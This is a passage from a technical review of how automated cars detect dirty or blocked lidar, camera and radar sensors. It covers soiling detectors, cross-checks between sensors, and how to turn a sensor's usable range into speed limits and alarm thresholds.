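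Neither test works well in the dark, because every sector is about equally quiet and raising the sensitivity makes little difference even behind clean glass. The software would need to check that there is enough daylight before relying on either result.

### Missing points

A patch of mud can leave a gap in the point cloud that stays in the same direction from the sensor while the car moves. It can also add a cluster of points very close to the sensor. A gap on its own is weak evidence, because open sky returns no points either. It is stronger evidence if the lidar detects road on both sides of the gap.

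In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) put acrylic sheets with various treatments in front of several lidars and measured how many points they removed from recordings of another car on a test track. At about 13 m, a 128-beam lidar received 2,050 points from the car without a treated sheet and 62 through the most heavily sandblasted one. The average brightness of the points fell from 24.1 to 4.9. That average leaves out pulses that never came back, so it understates the loss of light.

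The results for a lidar with no spinning parts were less regular. The researchers coated sheets with a clear sealant, which bent the light, and again recorded the car from about 13 m:

| Sealant on the sheet | Points from the car | Average brightness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 495 | 29.6 |
| Low | 428 | 29.0 |
| Medium | 454 | 24.9 |
| High | 303 | 27.2 |

The medium level removed fewer points than the low one, so the number of points does not reliably measure how bad a layer is. In another comparison at the same distance, this lidar received 666 points from the car with no sealant on its window. The two results with a clean window differ by about a quarter, so a detector that raised an alarm over a loss of that size could do so when the window is clean.

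### Two lidars behind dew, foam and oil

A research team in Graz, Austria, tested how two lidars respond to layers of dew, wet soil, foam, water, oil and artificial dirt made from pieces of plastic. The RIEGL LD05-A20 has a single beam and records the full returning signal, including reflections from the cover. The Ouster OS1-64 is a spinning car lidar with 64 beams.

*TinyLid* (Jati, Molan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Ouster test. The team put a clear plastic cylinder around the lidar and aimed it at a paper-covered aluminium sheet, 46 cm square and about 8.45 m away. Neither the lidar nor the target moved. Each layer covered its own section of the cylinder, and the team measured each section five times for 45 seconds, at ten scans a second. When clean, the lidar received 110 points from the target, according to the trade publication DVN.

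Dew, foam and a piece of artificial dirt covering the whole transmitter each blinded the RIEGL lidar completely. All three also caused reflections at its cover, which a timing test could detect.

Dew almost blinded the Ouster as well. Foam reduced the number of points and made the target appear further away. Artificial dirt removed every point, whether it covered the whole sensor or only a 20 mm square. The target took up about 3 degrees of the lidar's view. At 50 m, a gap of that angle would be about 2.7 m wide, enough to hide a car.

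Water affected the Ouster lidar so little that its results were statistically indistinguishable from those with a clean cover. Oil never removed all the lidar points. A fine mist of dew can do more harm than a visible coat of oil, so the thickness of a layer is a poor guide to its effect.

During the measurements, foam slid down the cover and heat from the sensor affected the dew. A lidar blinded by dew when the car starts on a damp morning may therefore recover as it warms up.

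### Learned detectors

Jati and colleagues used the Ouster recordings to train a small neural network, also called TinyLid. It converts the points from the target into an image of 11 by 11 cells and classifies it as no cover, a clean cover, soil, dew, oil, water or foam. They trained it on the first four measurements of each layer and tested it on the fifth.

TinyLid was right 96% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of dirty scans that the detector catches. A larger version that kept all three dimensions reached 0.97, and its errors often came from classifying dew as foam.

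The smaller network needs about 36 kilobytes of memory and 2.6 milliseconds per scan on a low-power microcontroller, so it could run inside the lidar itself. The timing comes from a simulation of the chip. Jati and colleagues tested accuracy with only one target at one distance. They left out the artificial dirt because it could remove every point, so a car would need a separate check for a completely blinded lidar.

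Recognising dirt is harder when the scene changes, because distance and dirt both weaken the echo. *AutoGrAN* (Jati, Molan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a 128-beam lidar on a car in an underground passage and at two distances in an outdoor car park. The researchers sprayed the lidar's cover with water, dust, mud, salt water or engine oil. They trained each detector in one of the three settings and tested it in the other two.

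The detector groups nearby points into small cubes and links neighbouring cubes into a network, or graph. It ignores empty cubes, which make up most of a lidar's view. Its average F1 score ranged from 0.90 to 0.94, depending on where it was trained. Nearly all the layers it missed were the lightest ones, but when tested in the passage, it also missed mud drops at every level. All its false alarms came from a clean plastic cover.

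*ANZIL* (Jati, Molan and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller version of this detector on the full recordings, where it averaged 0.88. A simpler method that compared overall statistics scored 0.93 when trained at 10 m in the car park and tested at 20 m, but 0.35 when trained at 20 m and tested in the passage.

The researchers also tested the version trained in the passage on recordings from moving cars, including two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes:

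| Recording | Window | Scans | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, day | Clean | 1,700 | 100% |
| nuScenes, day | Clean | 1,125 | 96.3% |
| nuScenes, night | Clean | 121 | 100% |
| Test car | Clean | 1,700 | 100% |
| Test car in light rain | Mud | 1,700 | 95.1% |

ANZIL gives an F1 score of 0.975 for the muddy drive, but that score is misleading. Every scan in the recording was dirty, so false alarms were impossible, and a program that always reported dirt would have scored 1. The detection rate of 95.1% is more informative, though the detector may have reacted partly to the rain. A test with a clean window in the same rain would have shown whether it could distinguish rain from dirt.

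The 3.7% error rate on the daytime nuScenes recordings amounts to about 42 false alarms. At ten scans a second, that rate would produce about 22 false alarms a minute, so a car should wait for several scans to be flagged as dirty before it responds. The check took roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds on a computer designed for vehicles, which is too slow to examine all ten scans a second.

Jati and colleagues also combined their detector with software that finds objects in the point cloud. It caught at least 97% of the scans in which the software was wrong with high confidence. But in two of the tests it also discarded 80% and 85% of the scans in which the software was right with high confidence. Most of those scans were taken through a dirty window that still let enough light through. A car that discarded every scan taken through a dirty window would lose a lot of useful data.

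*LiDAR Contamination Recognition Based on Optimized PointNet* (Wei, Quo and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest accuracy, more than 99%. The researchers simulated mud and leaves on the window of a lidar on city roads and trained a network to recognise whether the window had mud, leaves or nothing on it. The network is based on PointNet, which reads the lidar's points directly instead of converting them into a picture. They improved PointNet by adding the brightness of each echo to its input.

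That score isn't comparable with the others, because three distinct classes are easier to separate than light and heavy layers of similar materials. It would also be less impressive if the training and test scans came from the same drives, the kind of overlap that affected the WoodScape camera pictures.

### Road film, salt and ice

Artificial dirt is easier to apply and reproduce than real dirt, but it can be a poor substitute. In *Self-Aware LiDAR Sensors in Autonomous Systems using a Convolutional Neural Network*, Qu, Barton and colleagues (2020) placed markers of two sizes on a lidar and trained a network to recognise clear, lightly impaired and heavily impaired views. The network was right about 80% of the time in scenes that also appeared in its training data. Because a marker blocks a fixed part of the view and leaves the rest clean, the network had no examples of a thin film that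 weakens every beam.

Road film is probably the hardest deposit to recognise. Suppose a film covers the whole window and passes 70% of the light. Nearby cars still return plenty of points, but cars between 105 and 150 m away disappear, so that stretch of road looks empty. The lidar has no clean sector to compare with, and the film may reflect too little light to trigger a timing test. AutoGrAN detects light layers poorly, which suggests that a learned detector would also react only after the film had built up.

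AutoGrAN missed salt water only at the lightest level, but the test used a few sprays, which are different from the crust that builds up during a winter drive. When Stowe and colleagues tried salt in early tests with a stationary lidar, it blocked almost all the returns. They left it out of their later driving tests, so those don't show how a lidar behind a salty window performs on the road.

Researchers have tested frost and ice even less. James, Puhlfürst and colleagues (2018), in *Classification of LIDAR Sensor Contaminations with Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on dirt, salt and frost. According to AutoGrAN, it was about 80% accurate at telling clean windows from dirty ones, but the layers of contamination covered the whole window and there were no objects in front of the lidar. TinyLid argues for leaving out salt and frost because they are unlikely to stick to a lidar's cover.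 This is a weak reason, since frost forms on other exposed glass and a parked car's lidar produces no heat to prevent it.

The Graz team planned to test ice, accumulated snow, salt water and dried salt next, according to DVN. Dead insects also need testing. Possenti and colleagues list them, along with mud and dirt, as a cause of blind spots, but none of the learned detectors described here had a class for insects.

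The high scores for mud are therefore likely to carry over best to thick, wet mud. Methods that use a beam inside the glass or a timed reflection have an advantage for ice and road film because they don't need training examples. Engineers would still have to set the alarm limits using real deposits, including overnight frost and film from weeks of driving.

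## Can one sensor reveal that another is degraded?

If two sensors should both detect the same object, comparing their outputs can reveal a problem with one of them. This comparison, called a cross-check, can catch problems that a sensor's own tests miss, such as a thin film that leaves the picture looking normal. But a disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong.

### A van that only the radar detects

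Suppose a car's radar is tracking a van 60 m ahead. The forward camera covers the same stretch of road, but its software reports nothing there. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, describe simple tests for such a case:

1. Software takes camera and radar detections from nearly the same moment.
2. It discards any object outside the area that both sensors can see.
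3. It counts the remaining objects. If the counts differ, the test fails.
4. It also pairs each object with its nearest counterpart and checks that the two positions are less than 2.5 m apart and that both sensors report the same kind of object.

Here the radar detects one object and the camera detects none, so the count test fails. Mud may be hiding the van from the camera, or the camera's software may not recognise the van despite a clear view. The radar could also be wrong, either because it has detected a ghost object or because it is out of alignment and the van is really in the next lane.

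*Cross-Validating Sensors of an Autonomous Vehicle* (Zhu, Dolgov and Urmson, 2017) is a Google patent on checking sensors against each other. Patent claims published under the same title describe measuring how far two images of the same vehicle deviate from each other. Because sensors can also disagree briefly by chance, the car acts only after the number of failed comparisons passes a limit.

When two sensors disagree, a sensor's own tests can help to show which one is degraded. Suppose, for illustration, that either the camera or the radar is blocked but not both, and that cameras get blocked five times as often. The odds are then 5 to 1 that the camera is the blocked sensor. If a soiling detector catches 90% of blocked cameras and wrongly flags 5% of clear ones, an alarm raises those odds to 90 to 1. If there is no alarm, the odds fall to about 1 to 2, and the radar is more likely to be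 blocked. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) notes that self-diagnosis can be more accurate than diagnosis from outside because a component has access to its internal information.

### Adding a third sensor

If the car also has a lidar, it can compare three pairs of sensors. The table shows the results when one or more sensors miss a van.

| What misses the van | Camera and radar | Camera and lidar | Radar and lidar |
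|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Radar | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Lidar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Camera and lidar | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| All three | Agree | Agree | Agree |

If only one sensor has failed, the pattern of disagreements between sensors identifies it. But if the camera and lidar both miss a van that the radar detects, the pattern is the same as when only the radar misses it. A majority vote would then wrongly identify the radar as faulty. If all three sensors miss the van, every test passes because they agree.

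### Checks against the car's motion and a map

A car can check a sensor against the car's own movement, without relying on another sensor's view of the road. The patent *Detecting sensor degradation by actively controlling an autonomous vehicle* (2022) describes changing the car's speed or position, predicting how a sensor's readings should change, and comparing the prediction with the new readings.

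Another patent with that title applies this to radar. The car turns slightly and checks the sideways speed that the radar measures for another vehicle. If the car's heading changes by one degree while the vehicle ahead drives straight on at 30 m/s, that vehicle should appear to move sideways at about 0.5 m/s relative to the new heading. A reading well outside the expected range suggests a problem with the radar. The result is less reliable if the other vehicle changes lanes at the same moment.

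A map can provide a landmark at a known position. *Assessing perception of sensor using known mapped objects*, also a patent, describes counting the pixels that a landmark fills when the camera first detects it. A sign that fills 400 pixels at 50 m fills about 100 at 100 m, so the car can calculate the sign's distance from the count. If the camera normally detects such signs at 100 m but now detects them only at 50 m, its useful range has halved. The cause could be dirt or fog, and the car can respond to either by slowing down.

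Another patent in the series describes comparing the brightness of a landmark's lidar echoes with values stored in the map. If the lidar's window passes 70% of the light in each direction, the echoes should be about half as bright as usual. Rain or snow on the landmark could also change its brightness, so it makes sense to check several landmarks. The car also has to work out its position without using the lidar it is testing.

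### How many faults can a set of checks identify?

Antonante and colleagues distinguish detecting that something has failed from identifying what has failed. They list everything that could fail and record which of these failures each test covers. A syndrome is the combined results of all the tests, like a row of the table above. A system is κ-diagnosable if the syndrome always identifies the failures correctly when at most κ are present.

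Their main result, which builds on research into computers with several processors, gives conditions that guarantee this. It assumes that each test compares two items and gives the right answer unless both have failed, in which case it may pass or fail. With N possible failures, a system is κ-diagnosable if:

- κ is no greater than (N − 1)/2.
- Each possible failure appears in at least κ tests.
- For every whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, any group of N − 2κ + q possible failures shares tests with more than q possible failures outside the group.

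If each sensor can fail in only one way, the limit on identifiable failures for two sensors is (2 − 1)/2, or one half, so the car can't be sure of identifying even one. Three sensors that all check each other can identify one failure, and it takes five to identify two. Most of the sensors have to be working for the car to identify the failed ones.

The quality of the tests matters as much as their number. Antonante and colleagues applied their analysis to Apollo, an open-source automated driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They wrote 18 tests for 16 possible failures in its camera, lidar and radar detectors and in the software that combines their results. With perfect tests, the system could identify up to five simultaneous failures. With tests that could also pass when everything they covered had failed, the limit fell to three. The easiest tests to build could pass whenever any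 failure was present, and with those the limit was zero.

### Finding faults in simulated traffic

Antonante and colleagues then ran Apollo in a driving simulator with ten difficult scenes, including an overturned lorry, a hidden pedestrian and two turkeys in the road. They varied the time of day and added rain and fog. The tests ran every 0.3 seconds, and the researchers compared several ways of interpreting the results:

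| Rule for interpreting failed tests | Accuracy at identifying failures | Accuracy at detecting any failure |
|---|---|---|
| Blame everything the test covers | 84.9% | 89.1% |
| Blame the less trusted source | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Find the smallest set of failures that fits | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Find the most probable set of failures | 93.3% | 76.7% |

The probability method was the most accurate at identifying which failures had occurred but the least accurate of these methods at detecting that any had occurred, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A car could therefore become more cautious after any failed test and use the probabilities to decide which sensor to distrust. Each check labels 16 possible failures, so 93.3% accuracy still means about one wrong label per check.

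These figures include mistakes by the detection software as well as sensor problems. The tests compare lists of objects, so a camera that misses a deer because of mud produces the same result as a clean camera whose software overlooks the deer.

An extra scene with a deer shows the value and limits of cross-checks. The radar detected the deer but the camera didn't, and this mismatch raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 m/s and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. As it got closer, the deer left the radar's view and entered the lidar's. The lidar and camera both missed it, so their outputs matched and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again.

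In ten more runs at different times of day and in different weather, the first alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, and there were no false alarms. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test could take into account that an animal is unlikely to vanish just because it leaves one sensor's view.

### Treating radar as the reference

One way to identify a faulty sensor is to assume that another is always right. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this assumption about radar in *A Hybrid Fault Diagnosis Method for Autonomous Driving Sensing Systems*. They added 12 artificial faults to camera and lidar data from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. The faults included random noise, missing lidar points, and errors in the timing or alignment of the two sensors.

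Their software groups the radar's detections into objects and projects them onto the camera image. It then measures how far the objects found by the camera and lidar are from the radar's. It counts a deviation of at least 30% for the camera or 15% for the lidar as a fault. The limits are wide partly because the detection software takes time to run, so its results can lag behind the radar's.

A second program identifies the type of fault. For each picture and point cloud, it calculates the entropy, a measure of how complex the data is, and tracks it over time. Noise and missing data change the entropy in different ways, and a small neural network learns to recognise these patterns.

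The researchers tested the method on the recordings and on a car driving around a university campus, with the same artificial faults:

| | Recordings | Car on campus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at detecting faults | 96.9% | 95.3% |
| Average time to detect a fault | 0.81 s | 0.87 s |
| Reported accuracy at identifying the type | 90.1% | 82.9% |
| Average time to identify the type | 1.28 s | 1.36 s |

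There were no false alarms in data without added faults. A car travelling at 30 m/s would cover 26 m in the 0.87 seconds needed to detect a fault. The figures for identifying the type of fault are harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues report that the program made no wrong diagnoses on the recordings, and that they looked instead at the probabilities the network assigned to its answers. The 90.1% therefore seems to be the network's average confidence rather than the share of faults it identified correctly.

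The main weakness is that Jin and colleagues treated radar data as entirely accurate and disregarded its gaps and other drawbacks, a limitation they acknowledge. If wet snow covered the radar, software built on this assumption could report a fault in a camera that was correctly detecting the van. The experiments couldn't reveal this error because they included no radar faults. They also didn't test any sensor with mud, frost or snow on it.

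Trusting some sensors more than others can still be useful. In Antonante and colleagues' experiment, the "less trusted source" rule ranked radar highest and the camera lowest, and it was almost as accurate as the probability method. A safer version would lower the radar's rank whenever one of the radar's own tests suggested a blockage.

### How sensor fusion can hide a fault

Most automated cars combine their sensors' measurements into a single estimate, a process called fusion. Fusion software can give less weight to a sensor whose data looks unreliable. This keeps the car driving safely, but Possenti and colleagues point out that it doesn't by itself identify the faulty sensor or the kind of fault.

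A common way to combine sensor measurements is to weight each one by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. Suppose a camera and a radar each locate a vehicle with a typical error of about 1 m. They get equal weight, and if their errors are independent, the combined estimate has a typical error of 0.71 m. If dirt then triples the camera's error to 3 m, its weight falls from 50% to 10%, but the combined error rises only to 0.95 m. Software that checks only the combined estimate may therefore not detect that the camera is degraded.

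The car is then relying on the radar alone. If slush covers the radar an hour later, the car loses its last good measurement, even though it could have detected the first problem much earlier. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) studied what can happen when the combined picture is wrong. The researchers ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights and, in 9,661 of them, altered what the driving software perceived. Missed vehicles and blind areas both significantly increased the odds of a collision.

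Safety tests can also overlook a fault that sensor fusion hides. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a program that compares simulated drives with and without sensor faults. It covers 16 types of camera fault and 8 types of lidar fault, and searches for combinations that make the car drive unsafely. This is a good way to find dangerous faults, but a fault that fusion fully compensates for would not stand out, because the car would still drive safely.

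The car can compare data from its sensors before combining it, so that the combination doesn't hide a fault. *Systems and Methods for Identifying Perception Sensor Degradation* (2020), a patent application, uses detections from two sensors together with processed data from one of them. The car could also record how much weight fusion gives each sensor, and request cleaning or a workshop check if a sensor's weight stays low for a long time in good weather.

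### One snowfall, several blocked sensors

Cross-checks work best when sensors fail independently. If a camera and a radar are each blocked on 1% of winter drives, and the blockages are independent, both would be blocked on 1 drive in 10,000. But if half of the camera's blockages come from snowfalls that also block the radar, both would be blocked on 1 drive in 200, or 50 times as often.

Possenti and colleagues list rain, snow, ice, mud and condensation as problems for cameras, lidar and radar. If all three are blocked and report an empty road, comparing them will not reveal the blockage. EVKX's *Calibration, Cleaning and Sensor Health*, a guide on an electric-car website, also warns that the same obstruction may affect several sensors.

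Dry snow can block a camera and a lidar but is almost transparent to radar. If the camera and lidar both miss a van that the radar correctly detects, a majority vote would reject the radar's detection. Votes should therefore count for less when the same weather could have affected every sensor in the majority.

Sensors can share other causes of failure. Possenti and colleagues warn that software problems can delay or corrupt data before fusion, and that calibration errors can shift positions while each sensor still appears healthy.

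A car can reduce the risk by adding tests that don't depend on agreement between sensors. The ring-down of an ultrasonic sensor and the early reflections from a lidar's window can reveal deposits even if every sensor reports an empty road. Failure to detect a mapped landmark can also indicate a problem, unless snow has buried it.

### Can a camera-only car detect that it is blind?

Some cars, notably Tesla's, rely on cameras without lidar or radar. Critics argue that these cars have no independent sensor to detect when a camera is blinded. The trade publication Electronics360 argues that at Levels 3 to 5, only redundant sensor hardware can meet the safety requirements for perception. It cites a crash in which a Tesla Model S failed to recognise a light-coloured lorry crossing the road. That car did have radar, but its software wasn't fully set up to use it as a backup. The crash therefore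 supports the case for independent checks, but also shows that adding a second type of sensor is not enough.

Defenders of camera-only cars say that overlapping views and memory across frames can reveal a degraded camera. If two cameras cover the same area and only one detects a van, the disagreement shows that something is wrong. This works well for a patch of mud on one lens, but less well for darkness, low sun or a film across the windscreen, which can affect both cameras. Antonante and colleagues add that two classifiers trained on similar data can make the same mistake, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Some parts of the view may also be covered by only one camera.

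A system can check a single camera by comparing its current results with earlier ones. If a van is 40 m ahead in one frame, it shouldn't vanish in the next unless it has left the view or something has passed in front of it. When Antonante and colleagues added comparisons between consecutive sets of results, the best precision at identifying wrong detections rose from about 90% to 97%. The overall accuracy of the probability method barely changed, from 93.3% to 93.6%. Their simulated car also had lidar and radar, so the experiment doesn't show how much these comparisons would help a car with only cameras.

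Soiling detectors can find mud using only the camera's own picture, so the critics' argument is too strong if it means that a camera can never detect its own blindness. The argument is more convincing for thin films and for objects that the software misses in a picture that seems normal, because an independent distance measurement could expose those errors.

Overnight frost is hard to detect by comparing camera images, because every camera may start the drive without a clear image for comparison. A radar behind a thin layer of dry frost could still reveal the problem by detecting a vehicle ahead that the cameras had missed, but this check wouldn't work on an empty road, where there is no vehicle to detect.

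## How poor must the view be before the system acts?

A detector can estimate how much of a sensor is covered in dirt, but the system needs a measure of how much the dirt worsens the car's perception of the road. The amount of coverage often doesn't match the loss of perception, because dirt that blocks the view of the sky matters less than dirt that blocks the view of the road.

### Lost data and lost accuracy

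Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, present Occluded nuScenes, a version of the nuScenes driving recordings with artificial sensor problems at adjustable levels of severity:

| Sensor | Problem | Severity settings |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirt or water blur | Opacity of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 |
| Camera | Haze based on WoodScape soiling patterns | Four strengths of blur |
| Camera | Scratches | A range of patterns |
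| Radar | One of the five radars missing | On or off |
| Radar | Randomly missing points | 0% to 99% |
| Radar | Position errors | Typically 0.1 to 2 m |
| Lidar | A missing side or angle | For example, 30, 60 or 90 degrees at the front |
| Lidar | Randomly missing points | 0% to 99% |

The picture degrades unevenly from one setting to the next. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the clean picture, the three levels of dirt lowered the score by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88. The three levels of water blur lowered it by 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45, so doubling the opacity from 0.1 to 0.2 made almost no difference.

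Kumar and colleagues also ran three perception programs on the altered data. Accuracy fell by 27.6% for the program that outlines vehicles, 15.2% for the one that maps the road layout and 14.1% for the one that detects objects. They give one figure per program, so readers can't tell how accuracy changes as an obstruction gets worse.

The same group measured this for lidar. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, removed random lidar points and scored an object detector out of 100 for finding objects without reporting false ones:

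| Lidar points removed | Score with lidar alone | Score with lidar and a clean camera |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

With lidar alone, accuracy fell by 14 points when the share of lidar points lost rose from 80% to 90%. That was nearly twice the drop from losing the first 60%. A car that switched off its lidar when half the points were missing would lose a sensor that still worked fairly well. Detection worsened most for distant objects. In one example with 90% of the points lost, the detector missed an object and then found it 2.5 seconds later, when it was closer.

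The effect of a poor view also depends on the other sensors. Blurring parts of the camera pictures cut the score from 35.6 to 20.9 when the detector used only cameras, but from 68.5 to 65.7 when it also had a clean lidar. These averages may understate the danger of a patch of mud, because the researchers removed lidar points evenly across the scene, whereas mud can remove every point from one direction.

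### When poor pictures cause unsafe driving

A loss of accuracy matters most when it changes how the car drives. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Secci and Ceccarelli tested this in two stages. They first applied 130 camera failures to recorded pictures and ran six car-detection programs on them. Most of the 36 dirt patterns did little harm, but the effect of rain depended heavily on the size and number of drops. With the worst rain pattern, one program's score fell from 88% to 21%. With strong blur, every program scored below 60%, even though a person could still make out the vehicles.

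They then tested 17 of these failures on a simulated car that drove using one camera and its speed sensor. It made 150 trips with each failure and 150 with clean pictures, about 80 hours of driving in total. The clean trips produced four collisions. A black picture, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens gave the worst results. Most collisions happened on turns. The car completed some straight trips with a black picture because nothing was in its way, so a safe arrival is weak evidence that a car could see well enough.

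*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* describes the FADE tests on Baidu's Apollo software, which combines cameras with lidar. The researchers created 100 simulated scenarios for each fault and repeated the experiment ten times. They counted a violation if the car crashed, obstructed others, broke a speed limit, ran a red light or failed to arrive, provided it drove safely in the same scenario with healthy sensors.

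| Problem | Average violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
| Dust on the camera lens | 1.8 |
| Ice on the camera lens | 2.7 |
| Rain on the camera lens | 10.2 |
| Snow on the camera lens | 22.6 |
| Object blocking part of the camera lens | 25.8 |
| Broken camera lens | 34.2 |
| Rain and snow on the lidar | 85.8 |

FADE searches for the settings most likely to cause trouble, so these numbers don't measure how often a dirty sensor causes an unsafe drive on real roads. The researchers recreated some of the scenarios with a real car, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. When they covered parts of the lens with paper, an average of 60% of the selected violations happened again.

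Mist barely affected Apollo, whereas condensation was among the worst problems for Secci and Ceccarelli's camera-only car. The two experiments used different artificial deposits, but Apollo's lidar probably explains part of the difference. A carmaker therefore can't copy a limit such as "act when 20% of the lens is dirty" from one car to another. The limit depends on the deposit, its position and what the other sensors can still detect.

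### Turning range into a speed limit

For a sensor that looks ahead, a more useful measure is the distance at which it still reliably detects whatever the car may have to stop for. The car can compare this usable range with its stopping distance,

R = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t is the delay before braking starts and a is the deceleration. At 120 km/h, or 33.3 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² takes about 111 m. A delay of 1.5 seconds adds 50 m. If the usable range falls below about 161 m, the car can no longer be sure of stopping for a stationary lorry and should slow down or hand over to the driver. The deceleration is a cautious assumption for a car on a dry road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, 5 m/s² is the minimum that UN braking rules require of buses and heavier goods vehicles.

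Solving the equation for speed gives

v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − at.

Snow on the road lowers the limit further. *VLM-CASE* (2026) proposes adjusting a car's safety margins to its surroundings, using a safety formula that caps the assumed deceleration at the road's friction coefficient times gravity. A coefficient of 0.2, for example, allows only about 2 m/s².

| Usable range | Highest speed at 5 m/s² | Highest speed at 2 m/s² |
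|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 136 km/h | 92 km/h |
| 161 m | 120 km/h | 81 km/h |
| 112 m | 96 km/h | 66 km/h |
| 63 m | 67 km/h | 47 km/h |

The last two ranges are for a 200 m radar behind layers that weaken its signal by a total of 10 dB and 20 dB respectively. The limit also depends on what might be in the road. A radar that detects pedestrians at 80 m allows a speed of about 78 km/h at the higher deceleration, and a layer that halves this range cuts the limit to 50 km/h.

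Following another car takes much less range, because that car also needs distance to stop. If both travel at 120 km/h and brake equally hard, the one behind needs only the 50 m it covers before it starts braking. A car whose radar has a range of 63 m could therefore follow traffic smoothly for an hour and still be unable to stop for a lorry parked in the lane. The formula in *VLM-CASE* adds a margin for poor visibility that grows slowly as visibility starts to fall and much faster when it becomes very poor.

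If a driver needs five seconds to take control, a car at 120 km/h travels 167 m in that time, so it should start slowing down before the driver responds.

### Thresholds and waiting times

A single threshold can make a warning flicker. If the true range is 161 m and each estimate is off by a few metres, the warning will keep switching on and off. Engineers can prevent this by averaging the estimates, requiring a low value to last for a set time, and clearing the warning at a higher range than the one that triggers it, but each of these adds delay.

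Suppose a car estimates its range ten times a second, and each new estimate makes up 10% of a running average. It warns when the average has stayed below 161 m for two seconds and clears the warning when the average has stayed above 180 m for ten seconds. If slush suddenly cuts the range from 200 m to 100 m, the delays are as follows:

| Stage | Time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| The average falls below 161 m | 0.5 s | 17 m |
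| The car waits to confirm | 2 s | 67 m |
| **Total before the warning** | **2.5 s** | **83 m** |

After a wash restores the full range, the average takes 1.6 seconds to pass 180 m, and the warning clears ten seconds later. This slow return does little harm because the car is only driving more cautiously than necessary. The delay before the warning is more serious because during that time the car is travelling at 120 km/h with enough range for only 90 km/h.

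The waiting time can vary. If snow gradually cuts the range from 200 m to 100 m over half an hour, the range falls by only about half a metre during a ten-second wait. The car can therefore wait longer when the estimated range is only just below the limit, and less after a large, sudden drop.

### False alarms when blockages are rare

The share of false alarms grows when blockages are rarer than in the earlier example, where about one alarm in three was correct. Suppose a sensor is blocked in 1 minute of every 1,000, and its detector catches 99% of the blocked minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the clear ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving, that gives 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are correct. Someone who drives for an hour a day would get about four false alarms a week and one correct alarm about every 17 days.

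Requiring alarms in two consecutive minutes may still leave many false alarms, because whatever causes them, such as an empty snowfield, may still be there a minute later. If half of the false alarms lasted into the second minute, about 500 would remain and only 16% of alarms would be correct. If the errors were independent, about 98 correct alarms and 10 false ones would remain, so 91% would be correct. A second test that responds to different signs of dirt would help more than repeating the first.

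The weather also changes how likely an alarm is to be correct. If snowfall blocks the sensor in 1 minute out of 20, about 84% of the same detector's alarms are correct. A car could then act on weaker evidence in snow than on a dry summer day, as long as the snow doesn't also cause more false alarms.

### What each mistake costs

A false alarm can switch off emergency braking, and frequent ones may lead drivers to ignore warnings. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes this alarm fatigue as a key challenge for monitoring systems, although its experiments didn't involve drivers.

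If the system misses a poor view or warns of it late, the car keeps driving on that view. Writing about cars above Level 2, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* that overlooking a pedestrian is generally worse than braking for one who isn't there. They add that another sensor can check a reported pedestrian, but a missed pedestrian produces no report to check.

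If p is the probability that the sensor really is degraded, acting is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M),

where F is the cost of acting needlessly and M is the cost of failing to act. An alarm that is right 9% of the time justifies a response only if a miss would cost more than about ten times as much as a needless response. Running a washer or slowing down slightly could easily pass that test. Stopping in a motorway lane is much riskier, so the car should first look for stronger evidence. One detector can therefore have several thresholds, one for each response.

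### Predicting missed objects directly

Some recent research tries to predict when perception software will miss something, instead of measuring dirt on the sensor. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors the internal signals of a neural network that detects objects with lidar. It summarises these signals over several frames and estimates whether the network is missing a road user within 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side.

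In tests on nuScenes, the network missed at least one such road user in about 15% of frames. To catch 95% of these frames, TRIM also had to flag 75.9% of the frames without a miss, compared with 81.8% for a version that looked at one frame at a time. At that setting, only about 18% of the frames TRIM flagged would contain a miss, barely more than the 15% expected from flagging frames at random. When the target was lowered to catching 50% of the frames with a miss, TRIM flagged 23.9% of the frames without one.

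TRIM's predictions were almost as good 1.5 seconds ahead as for the current frame, though Yatbaz and colleagues note that this may be partly because misses tend to persist. The 50 m zone is also too short for a motorway, since it supports speeds of only about 58 km/h under the braking assumptions above.

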